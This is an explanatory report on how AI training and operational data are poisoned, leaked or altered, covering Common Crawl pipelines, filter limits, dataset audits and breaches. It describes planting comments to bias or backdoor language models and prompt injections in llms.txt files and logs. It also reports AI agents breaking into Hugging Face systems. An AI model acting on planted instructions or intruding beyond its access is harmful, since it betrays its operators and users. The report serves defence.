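# How Large AI Data Collections Are Manipulated and Compromised, and Why They Are Hard to Protect

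## What data AI systems collect and create, and what it means to compromise it

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in general use learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers. A training program adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model reproduces patterns in an enormous body of examples, so anyone who changes the examples can change the model. After training, the system takes in documents, messages and measurements as it works, and altered documents can lead it to wrong or harmful actions. There is too much of both kinds of data for people to read through, which makes tampering hard to notice.

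*Training data* is the set of examples a model learns from. *Operational data* is what a deployed system reads while working, such as a web page it has just looked up, notes it saved from an earlier conversation, or the logs of a server it looks after. *Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering data so that a system that learns from it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term only for attacks on training data and treats planting text in operational data as a separate class of attack, but other researchers also speak of poisoning a document store.

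### The route of one comment

A reader's comment on a motoring site, claiming that one make of car is more reliable than another, can reach a language model through its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. The site stores the original comment in a database, which its server uses to build the page. A crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, then copies the page. Much of the text used to train AI comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Its crawler saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, and Graf and colleagues found that comments are generally present in plain text at that point.

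*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August 2026 release of Common Crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched in two weeks. Uncompressed, the release takes up 360 tebibytes (about 396 trillion bytes). Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, so a comment that stays on its page may well enter the archive several times. Releases have shrunk somewhat since October 2025, for which Common Crawl listed 2.61 billion pages.

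In each release, WARC files contain the raw pages, WAT files contain metadata about them, and WET files contain their extracted plain text, so our comment is already in two of these files as well as the site's database. Old releases stay online, as Grounding Page's *Common Crawl Web Corpus* notes, so if the site's owner deletes the comment next week, that removes only the original. The archive itself is also copied, and the April 2026 crawl is stored both in Amazon's cloud and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

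A developer now turns the archive into a *corpus*, a large body of text or images assembled for training. Most companies keep this stage private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, publishes it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 built the corpus Dolma 3 for its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 took 104 Common Crawl releases, running through the end of 2024, and used an extraction program that removes the HTML code and keeps the words. The code showed where the article stopped and the comments began, so removing it merges the two into one run of text. This loses some of the text's *provenance*, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. The corpus may keep the page's address, but it generally does not record that a stranger wrote the last forty words.

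Most documents drop out along the way. *Olmo 3* gives a count after each step for the web portion:

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters (blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, language) | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
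| Selection by topic and quality for the training mix | 3.15 billion |

To find exact copies, Ai2 computed a *hash* of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. A page with one new comment has a new hash, so this step treats it as a different document. The next step might identify it as a near-copy, but Ai2 kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so if two captures of a page differ only by an added comment, the one with the comment is kept. A classifier then scores each remaining document for quality. Graf and colleagues point out that filters of this kind mostly assess whole documents and do not separate a page's main text from what visitors added to it. *Inclusion probability* is the chance that content placed on the web passes all these steps and ends up in a finished corpus.

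With scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias added, the Dolma 3 pool contained 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ai2 drew its main training mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens from that pool. It deliberately repeated some of the better-scoring text, so the same page can appear in the mix more than once.

Dolma 3 was still in use in November 2026, though in a slightly different form. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of an experimental type of language model, counted 6.35 trillion tokens in its copy of the mix, using a different method of splitting text. It also kept the repeated passages that Ai2's files mark for removal, because the files do not state how to remove them. This affects 14.3 percent of the documents. Even the mix that Ai2 released is a reconstruction of what its training runs sampled. Two laboratories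 that both report training on Dolma 3 may therefore have trained on different text, even if no one tampered with it.

Training runs in stages. In *pre-training*, the first and largest, the model learns general patterns from the whole mix. In *fine-tuning*, developers train that model further on chosen examples to suit it to a task or teach it to follow instructions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine. Whatever influence the comment had is now spread through the weights, where nobody can look it up or delete it like a file. However, NIST lists attacks that get a model to reproduce passages of its training data. Every saved copy of the weights carries the comment's influence, and so may any model that another developer fine-tunes from them.

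If the comment was one of many in a poisoning campaign, the model might come to favour one car maker in general. The campaign might also plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. NIST gives the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing a square of white pixels. Testing that classifier on ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

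The route ends when a user asks the finished model which car to buy and the comment influences the answer. Ai2 (2025) released a tool in April 2025, OlmoTrace, that partly retraces this route for Ai2's own models by showing the training documents that contain text matching a model's answer. A match shows where the wording occurs but does not establish that this document, among billions, caused the answer.

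### What a running system reads and writes

The comment can also reach the user without any training, through *retrieval*. Software looks up documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. NIST observes that this lets an operator change the information a system uses without retraining it. Anyone else who can edit the documents can do the same, and the edit takes effect at the next question. Retrieval can also create more copies, because the operator may keep the page in a document store and the record of the conversation may quote it.

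AI systems also create a lot of data while running. Chatbot conversations produce transcripts, and some assistants save memories for later sessions. Developers also use models to generate *synthetic data*, which they use to train the same model or another one. Data from users can also affect training in less obvious ways. Ai2 included WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, among the examples of good text it gave its quality classifier. Those conversations therefore influenced which web pages went into Dolma 3.

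Computer systems also produce *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and traces they record about themselves. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) puts the volume for a modern enterprise at tens to hundreds of terabytes of logs a day. That range fits the biggest producers but looks high for a typical firm. In Chronosphere's undated survey, *The state of log data*, 22 percent of organisations reported a terabyte or more a day and 12 percent reported ten or more. A company producing ten terabytes a day writes as much in 40 days as a Common Crawl release contains. But He and Yu cite studies in which 80 to 90 percent of log bytes were fixed boilerplate, such as repeated field names.

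The volume of logs and telemetry is rising quickly. *Enterprises spend USD $2.5 million on logging tools* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 450 technology leaders at large companies, in which that volume had grown by 93 percent in twelve months as AI workloads increased. Dynatrace, the software company that ran the survey, adds that nearly half of organisations discard or never collect some of their logs, and leave out an average of 86 percent of log data. Dynatrace and Chronosphere both sell log management products, so their figures are best treated as rough estimates.

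### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group harm to data into losses of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality is lost when people see data they have no right to see. Availability is lost when people or systems that need the data cannot get it. *Data integrity* is lost when data changes by accident or without authorization, or when people cannot trust it for its purpose.

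Moltbook is a social network where AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) post and comment. An incident there began as a failure of confidentiality. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz told the site's maintainer that its database was open to the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens (which work as passwords for agents), some 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, a few of which contained keys to accounts at other companies.

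Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could also write to the platform's core systems without logging in. The maintainer's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but left public posts writable, which Wiz researchers confirmed by changing a live post. An outsider could have used the same access to insert instructions aimed at the thousands of agents that read the site. The maintainer blocked writing about three hours after the first report. Wiz described no malicious edits but noted that the exposure called into question the integrity of every post, vote and score from that period. It judged write access a far greater risk than data exposure alone.

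Moltbook's leak also threatened integrity in another way, because an attacker with a stolen token could post as the agent it belonged to. Locking the database doesn't prevent this, since the attacker submits the forged post normally with valid credentials, and the risk remains until someone replaces the tokens.

Lost data can mislead a machine that relies on it. He and Yu consider an agent that monitors a company's servers and finds no error messages. The servers may be healthy, or the messages may have been lost on the way, and conventional logs give the agent no way to tell which. The agent can therefore mistake a failure of availability for evidence that the servers are healthy. Companies that discard most of their logs to save money cause some of this uncertainty themselves.

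### Whose authority a change lacks

In the simplest kind of unauthorised change, an intruder breaks into a system and alters a file. An insider can do the same damage without breaking in. For example, a contractor hired to label training examples could use their authorised access to add false labels. NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), a joint government guidance document, tells organisations to guard the data they take in against both threats. The standard defence is access controls, the passwords and permissions that determine who may read or change a file. These work better against intruders than against insiders, because they can limit which files an employee may use but cannot prevent misuse of the access the job requires.

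The motoring comment fits neither description. The visitor used an open comment form, Common Crawl fetched a public page, and the developer chose to build on Common Crawl. Nobody altered a stored file after its creation. Even if the comment was a lie written for language models to learn, its writer needed no access to anything private. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot get into a developer's code, data or weights and does not even know which pages the crawler will visit. Access controls on the corpus would not stop the false text, because the developer's own software writes it in. A hash taken on arrival would still match, because the text would not have changed since then.

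Web crawls already pick up prompt injections, which are passages written so that a model will obey them as instructions. Some sites publish a file named llms.txt for language models to read. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. That is rare, but site owners can put whatever they want in their own files. Strangers can also insert text into a company's logs by sending requests to its server, which routinely records their text, and He and Yu warn that agents that read those logs may act on it.

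Whether text that was false from the start violates data integrity depends on the definition. NIST's *data integrity* entry covers only unauthorised alteration in storage, processing or transit, so such text does not violate it. An industrial security standard quoted in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, explicitly limits the term to whether values stay constant, not whether their source is trustworthy. The US intelligence community's definition, which NSA adopts, is wider and also covers provenance. The narrow definition leaves out too much for training data. NIST itself counts it as an integrity violation when an attacker forces an AI system to produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a corpus unaltered since collection can cause this.

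The line between lawful publication and abuse is not always clear. A single false comment is ordinary online, but a program that posts a hundred thousand of them probably breaks the rules of most of the sites it visits. The sites set those rules themselves. Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require a login before anyone can comment. This would be an access control, but the owners of millions of separate sites would have to install it, and the model's developer could not do it for them.

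## Why very large datasets are hard to inspect and govern

A developer who cannot stop strangers from writing on the pages it collects could try to check the text before training on it, but there is too much for people to read. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of the Dolma 3 training mix, holds a little over 11 trillion words, because an English token averages roughly three quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so reading the whole corpus would take about 375,000 working years.

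Even a staff large enough to read the whole corpus would probably miss an attack. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If 250 documents were spread evenly through this corpus, there would be one for every 1,500 years of reading. Most readers would never see one, and a reader who did would have no others to compare it with.

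### Searching with software

Developers therefore use software to search the data, and the software makes mistakes. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of the clean documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Nearly 10 billion clean documents | about 10 million | about 9.99 billion |

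Only one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 80 working years to check all the flagged documents. Catching every poisoned document instead of 99 percent would hardly change the workload, because almost all of it comes from false alarms. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector would have to wrongly flag at most one in 40 million clean documents.

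However, a developer that only wants a clean corpus can discard all 10 million flagged documents without checking them and lose just 0.1 percent of its data. Ai2 discarded almost 99 percent of the web documents it started with, so losing another 0.1 percent would matter little. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 250 in the experiment. Rarity therefore makes poisoned documents much harder to investigate than to discard. Someone who wants to know who planted the text, or whether last year's model also learned from it, still has to find 248 documents among 10 million.

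This reply depends on having such a detector, and developers can measure how often it catches poison only for the kinds they already know about. The 0.1 percent of text discarded is also unlikely to be a random sample. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that careless filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

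In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of pieces of public content for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and removed 1,098,047 suspected items before training its models. According to its transparency report for that year, human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of these and judged the other 99.60 percent to be false alarms. The discarded data was a tiny share of the total, so the errors did Amazon's models little harm.

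The false alarms caused more trouble elsewhere, because Amazon had reported the flagged items to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the head of the center's tip line, who called the volume an outlier and asked where the data had come from. Commentary at the time, including a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, assumed that every report concerned known abuse images. Those accounts are now out of date because of Amazon's later review.

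False alarms are much less of a problem when software can test each one. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search by Truffle Security for passwords and API keys, the codes that give one program access to another's services. Truffle used twenty servers to scan the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, which held 2.67 billion pages. Many strings on the web that look like working keys have expired or were only examples, so Truffle's software tried each candidate on the service it belonged to and counted only those that worked.

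Truffle's scan of Common Crawl found 11,908 working keys and passwords on 2.76 million pages. One key appeared 57,029 times. Although the title refers to DeepSeek's training data, Leon did not have that corpus and used Common Crawl as a stand-in for what such companies train on. Truffle could check with a server whether a key worked, but there is no similar test for a poisoned comment, since no server can confirm whether praise for a car is sincere.

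### Auditing a sample

Auditors can also examine a small random sample of a dataset closely and use it to estimate what the rest contains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) used this method on DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators built from Common Crawl. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it, or 12.8 million samples, and searched them for personal information.

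Hong and colleagues looked for résumés and cover letters by searching the text inside the images for words such as "resume". They found 3,770 candidates and successfully downloaded 3,634. People reviewed these and kept 805 that were legible and did not describe an obviously invented person. For 168 of them, the auditors found a real person online who matched the document in at least three details, such as job title or college. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in the whole dataset, which is low because the keyword search misses some résumés and many real people have no public profile. Some of the documents included home addresses, dates of birth, and government identity numbers. The auditors also found credit cards, passports, and driving licences in the sample.

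CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring the faces that a detector found. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 of the images with a second detector, which flagged faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed human faces, and the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, the full dataset would contain 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces are small, so identifying the person from the face alone would often be difficult, but some are sharp.

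Inspecting a random sample works for problems that are fairly common, but it is of little use for finding 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion. A random 0.1 percent of that corpus would contain none of them about 78 percent of the time. Otherwise, it would usually contain only one, which auditors would still have to recognise among 10 million documents.

Investigators have found rarer material when someone else had already compiled a list of what to look for. LAION-5B was a public dataset of 5.8 billion image links, used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared fingerprints of its images with databases of known child sexual abuse images. The study also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside bodies checked. 404 Media reported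 3,226 suspected items, 1,008 of them externally validated. A random sample of 0.1 percent of the dataset would have contained about one of those 1,008.

LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) compared its images with 16.2 million fingerprints, most of them from two child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matching links. It did not need to open any links because it had computed fingerprints of the images in early 2023 as a precaution against tampering.

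LAION then removed about 65 million more samples, 1.1 percent of the dataset, which an automated classifier had rated as very probably unsafe and which also contained suspicious keywords. That is roughly 29,000 samples for each of the 2,236 links that matched a fingerprint. Figures for the original dataset therefore no longer describe the version available for download today. LAION argues that 2,236 is an upper limit and disputes higher estimates. However, the limit applies only to images that the organisations had catalogued by July 2024, since fingerprints cannot identify uncatalogued images.

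### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

CommonPool and LAION-5B are tables of web addresses and captions. The images themselves are not included, so anyone who wants them runs a program that fetches them from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues say datasets are published this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes.

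When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, its contents can change after it is published. All of CommonPool's images were available when its curators assembled it in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the addresses in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer returned an image. Dead links accounted for 35.4 percent of these failures, and in another 19.0 percent the server refused permission. Some of the refused images still opened when the auditors visited the addresses by hand, which suggests that the sites were blocking the download program.

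CommonPool supplies images by web address, so two developers who train on it a year apart train on somewhat different images. A later auditor cannot see exactly what either of them used. The picture at an address can differ from the one the curators saw because the site's owner changed it or a stranger bought the domain after it expired.

Lists of addresses also make it harder for website owners to control how others use their pages. A site can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl respects these files, but CommonPool draws on crawls from 2014 to 2022, and many sites did not restrict AI crawlers until 2023 or later. Hong and colleagues found that the standard download program ignored current robots.txt files. It obeyed a separate tag on individual images, but an owner who wanted to refuse would have to tag every image on the site.

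### Missing licences and source records

A licence sets out what the owner of a dataset allows others to do with it, but does not show whether the contents are true. It is one of the few records that should accompany every copy, so if it has been lost, information about who made the data and from what may also be missing.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. The team worked with legal experts to trace each dataset to its creators and compare the licence they found with the one listed on popular hosting sites. Depending on the site, 69 to 72 percent of the datasets had no licence listed. Manual tracing reduced this to 31 percent, so much of the missing information existed but was not on the sites where developers looked for it. On GitHub, 29 percent of the datasets were labelled with a more permissive licence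 than their creators intended, often because someone had mistaken the licence for the accompanying code for a licence to the data.

Those percentages are for 2023, and two larger audits have since followed licences further along the supply chain. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined datasets labelled with licences that allow almost any use. Such licences usually require each copy to include the licence text, but 96.5 percent of these datasets lacked it.

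*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3 percent included at least one item with no declared licence. Where every item had a licence, restrictive terms rarely survived. For example, licences that require users to share adapted versions on the same terms reached the application in only 4.7 percent of cases. The paper also cites a count in which 74.7 percent of all datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence label. The samples are too different to establish a trend since 2023, but nothing in them suggests that the gap in licence information has closed.

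Both audits could follow only models whose developers declare their training datasets. According to the July audit, only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face do. Large developers' technical reports are often vague as well. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 requirements for pre-training, and the average release met 8.9. Only three releases met the requirement to describe the mix of subject areas or sources in the corpus, and two met the requirement on languages.

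Disclosure often shrinks over time. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in 6. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, while its later reports described them only in broader terms. Even Olmo 3, among the best documented models in the audit, met only 17 of the 24 requirements. These scores are somewhat harsh, because Islam and Zaman credited information from an earlier report only if the developer stated that it still applied. Still, unless a law requires more disclosure, outsiders who learn that a source was poisoned often won't be able to tell which models used it.

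### Repeated repackaging

Developers seldom collect all their data themselves. They merge existing datasets into collections, and other developers merge those collections into larger ones. The Flan Collection, one of those in Mahari and colleagues' audit, combines 450 datasets. People who use a collection tend to cite only the collection, so their work doesn't record the original sources. To trace those sources, the initiative's volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers.

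In a typical result from the July audit, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, appears in 1,656 applications on GitHub and has a licence that permits nearly any use. But of the 21 training datasets its makers list, nine have no declared licence, and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms. A programmer who reads only the model's own label will not learn about the missing licences or the conditions.

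Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, after several developers had trained on it. Authors sued Anthropic, one of those developers, and a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026. The licence gave no protection because liability depended on where the books had come from.

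Most of the gaps come from relatively few datasets. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on an unlicensed dataset. Correcting the records of a small number of widely used datasets would therefore close many of the gaps. The same concentration would help an attacker, because altering one widely used dataset could affect many models and the applications built on them. For example, ImageNet-1K, an image collection with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models in the audit, and 1,709 applications use those models.

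### Filters that judge whole documents

Automated filters could in principle remove bad text without anyone knowing its source. But the usual filters score whole pages, so a short comment barely affects a long article's score. Graf and colleagues tested this by replacing the comments on real pages with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, that favoured one company over its rival.

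After text extraction, 5.5 percent of the altered pages passed all the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages of the same kind that kept their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Most pages in both groups failed, largely because of content outside the comments. A planted comment is more likely to pass when the article above it is well written, and a strict filter that rejects a poor page also discards any good comments on it.

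A developer could score each paragraph separately, but a few dozen words give a classifier little evidence, and an ordinary-sounding opinion about cars would probably pass. Removing repeated passages, as Ai2 does, may catch a comment posted word for word on thousands of sites, but it works less well if the attacker rewords the comment each time.

### Copies that cannot be recalled

Finding bad data does not remove it from the copies people have already downloaded. When LAION withdrew its dataset, it could delete only the copies it controlled and ask other holders to delete or clean theirs. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean a dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

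Models trained on the data also remain in circulation. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an early version of Stable Diffusion stayed available on Hugging Face until August 2024, when the company Runway removed it, eight months after LAION had withdrawn the dataset. Stanford had singled out this version as the most popular model for making explicit images. Anyone who had downloaded it before its removal could keep using it.

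Bad data can also go unnoticed for years while people keep downloading it. NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to train software for detecting nudity, became available for download in June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found more than 120 images of known abuse victims in it. By then, over 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. CommonPool and its related datasets had 2.2 million downloads by the time of Hong and colleagues' audit.

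Old copies are also hard to clean, because a list of illegal links to delete would also help people find the material. LAION instead had holders compare their copy with the cleaned version and delete every link missing from the new one. The cleaned version also leaves out tens of millions of harmless links, which hide the few thousand illegal ones.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely copied set of scanned tobacco company documents, found Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees and job applicants. These people never agreed to this use of their information. The auditors released a cleaned version but withheld the locations of the sensitive details because the originals are still available elsewhere. Anyone with the old version therefore has to replace it or find the details themselves.

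Leaked passwords and keys are easier to deal with. Truffle Security considered it impractical to explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, so it contacted the companies whose services the keys unlocked. Those companies revoked or replaced several thousand keys. The old keys are still in the December 2024 crawl, but they no longer work. No company can revoke a home address or a poisoned document, so each holder of the data has to delete its own copy.

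## Who can reach and change stored data

Each copy of a dataset is stored where some people and programs can access it. *Read access* lets them view and copy the data, and *write access* lets them add to it, overwrite it or delete it. Someone who posts false text on a public website needs neither, but filters remove most web text before training. Someone with write access to a finished corpus can add text after the last filter has run, so that text is almost certain to be included in the training data.

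### People and programs that hold access

A company that trains models often keeps its data in rented cloud storage. Its cloud administrators can read and change nearly everything there, and they decide what others may do. The programs that fetch and filter text also have to write to the store, so each has a credential (a password or key that the store accepts). Researchers save new versions of the data and share files with outsiders through links. Labelling contractors supply judgements that go into the training examples. If the company publishes a dataset, the hosting site's staff and software can also reach the public copy.

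AI agents now hold credentials too, because an agent that maintains a server has to log in to it. Foma (2026) points out that any record of what the agent saw may contain those credentials. In Hermes, an open-source agent program, the tool for exporting a user's profile left out the files known to hold passwords but included error reports with keys in plain text.

More people tend to gain access to a dataset as it grows. Teams often copy a dataset for each experiment so that one group's changes do not affect another's results, and every copy has its own permissions and may outlast the experiment. Engineers are also tempted to grant access to a whole store, because choosing among millions of files takes time and a training job that lacks permission for one folder may fail halfway through. A filtering program can rewrite billions of records in one run, and although colleagues can review the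 program, they cannot read all the records it changed.

### Public links and open databases

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers put a link in a public code repository so anyone could download their image recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private files. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

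The link used a SAS token, a feature of Microsoft's Azure cloud service that builds a signed permission into a web address. Whoever creates the token chooses how much of the account it covers, whether it allows changes, and when it expires. Microsoft's link gave full control, so anyone who had it could overwrite or delete files as well as read them. The models were in a file format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that infected the computers of people who downloaded them.

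The link was set to expire in October 2021, but the day after that date someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later, almost three years after it first appeared. Microsoft told The Record that the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but this does not establish whether anyone had altered the models.

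Wiz found an even simpler failure in January 2025, when it discovered that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had left a database of logs open to the internet without a password. Anyone who found the database had full control of it. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. The entries went back to 6 January, but the database may have become public earlier or later. DeepSeek closed it promptly after hearing from Wiz. For ethical reasons, Wiz's researchers did little more than list what the database contained, so their work provides no evidence of whether anyone had tampered with it.

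*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2026, in which the exposed files included business documents and people's private conversations with AI.

### Suppliers and their credentials

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its 2026 breach began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code that steals credentials in LiteLLM, a third-party, open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

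Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. Many of the other details come from the extortion gang Lapsus$, which claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

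Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The labs were mainly worried that the thieves might have learned their training methods. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions over exposed data that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. None of these reports describes altered training examples, and the only proven alteration is the one in LiteLLM.

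Another 2026 breach led from a store of AI data to altered software. In October, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered that intruders were using its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated group took billing information and secrets. Later that month, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and also gained access to datasets.

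Cursor, a Fireworks customer, makes a programming tool with built-in AI agents. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, which are records of the agents' coding sessions. Foma notes that Cursor had permission to use these sessions for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* attributes the attack to that key, which Fireworks had exposed.

The key was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to change the traces. But some traces contained customers' credentials that nobody had removed. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that under 0.01 percent of customers had credentials leaked this way. The attacker used these credentials to get into other Cursor systems, where they found a credential for the servers that deliver extensions to users.

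On 29 October the attacker used it to plant a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, designed to give them lasting remote access to users' computers. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the copy was available for about eleven hours and that up to 5,000 developers were exposed to it.

A break-in at a dataset host could affect many developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

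### Insiders

The clearest case of an insider changing training data is a deletion at a technology company in Beijing. The company had moved its AI short-drama team's files to a new server cluster and told the team that their access to the old cluster had ended. Everyone acknowledged the message, but at least one old login still worked.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) that an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to the old cluster on the afternoon of 3 September 2024 and could not find the drama team's folder. Wang then opened the AI games team's folder, ordered the system to delete everything in it, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before maintenance staff traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models that generate 3D objects from text and their training data, and halted all of the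 games team's related projects.

Wang called the deletion an accident. Prosecutors used chat records from Wang's phone to show that it was deliberate and that Wang had long used company resources for private jobs, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered Wang to pay about 204,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) for repairing the data. Wang lost an appeal in June 2026.

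ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern surnamed Tian of altering code to disrupt a research project's training runs, out of anger at how the team shared its resources. According to TechNode (2024), the alleged tampering took place in June and July 2024, and ByteDance dismissed Tian in August. The company sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. ByteDance rejected rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. If ByteDance's account is right, an insider spoiled a model's training without touching the dataset. Locking the dataset would not have prevented this, because the training code determines which examples a model sees and how it learns from them.

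### Whether tampering is rare or goes unnoticed

LiteLLM, the Cursor extension and the Beijing deletion all involved proven changes, but the first two were changes to software, and Wang destroyed data instead of falsifying it. No one has shown in any of these cases that an intruder or employee quietly edited stored training data to make a model learn something false, either because people rarely do this or because their victims rarely notice.

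Their motives suggest that attackers rarely alter stored training data. The groups behind the Mercor and Fireworks breaches wanted money, and thieves can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it immediately. Altered training data benefits an attacker only if a developer trains on it, perhaps months later, and the resulting model behaves as the attacker planned. When Cursor's attacker had a chance to change something, they chose to change software that could give them control of other people's computers the same day.

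However, exposure is much easier to find than tampering. Wiz can detect an open database from outside, but telling whether its contents have changed usually requires earlier copies and records that only the owner would have, and the owner may not have them either. Azure keeps no record when someone creates a link like Microsoft's, because the user's own computer generates it. Azure logs the use of such links in detail only if an administrator turns logging on for each storage account, and logging costs more for busy accounts. By default, Azure keeps summary figures on account activity for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time Microsoft's link was public.

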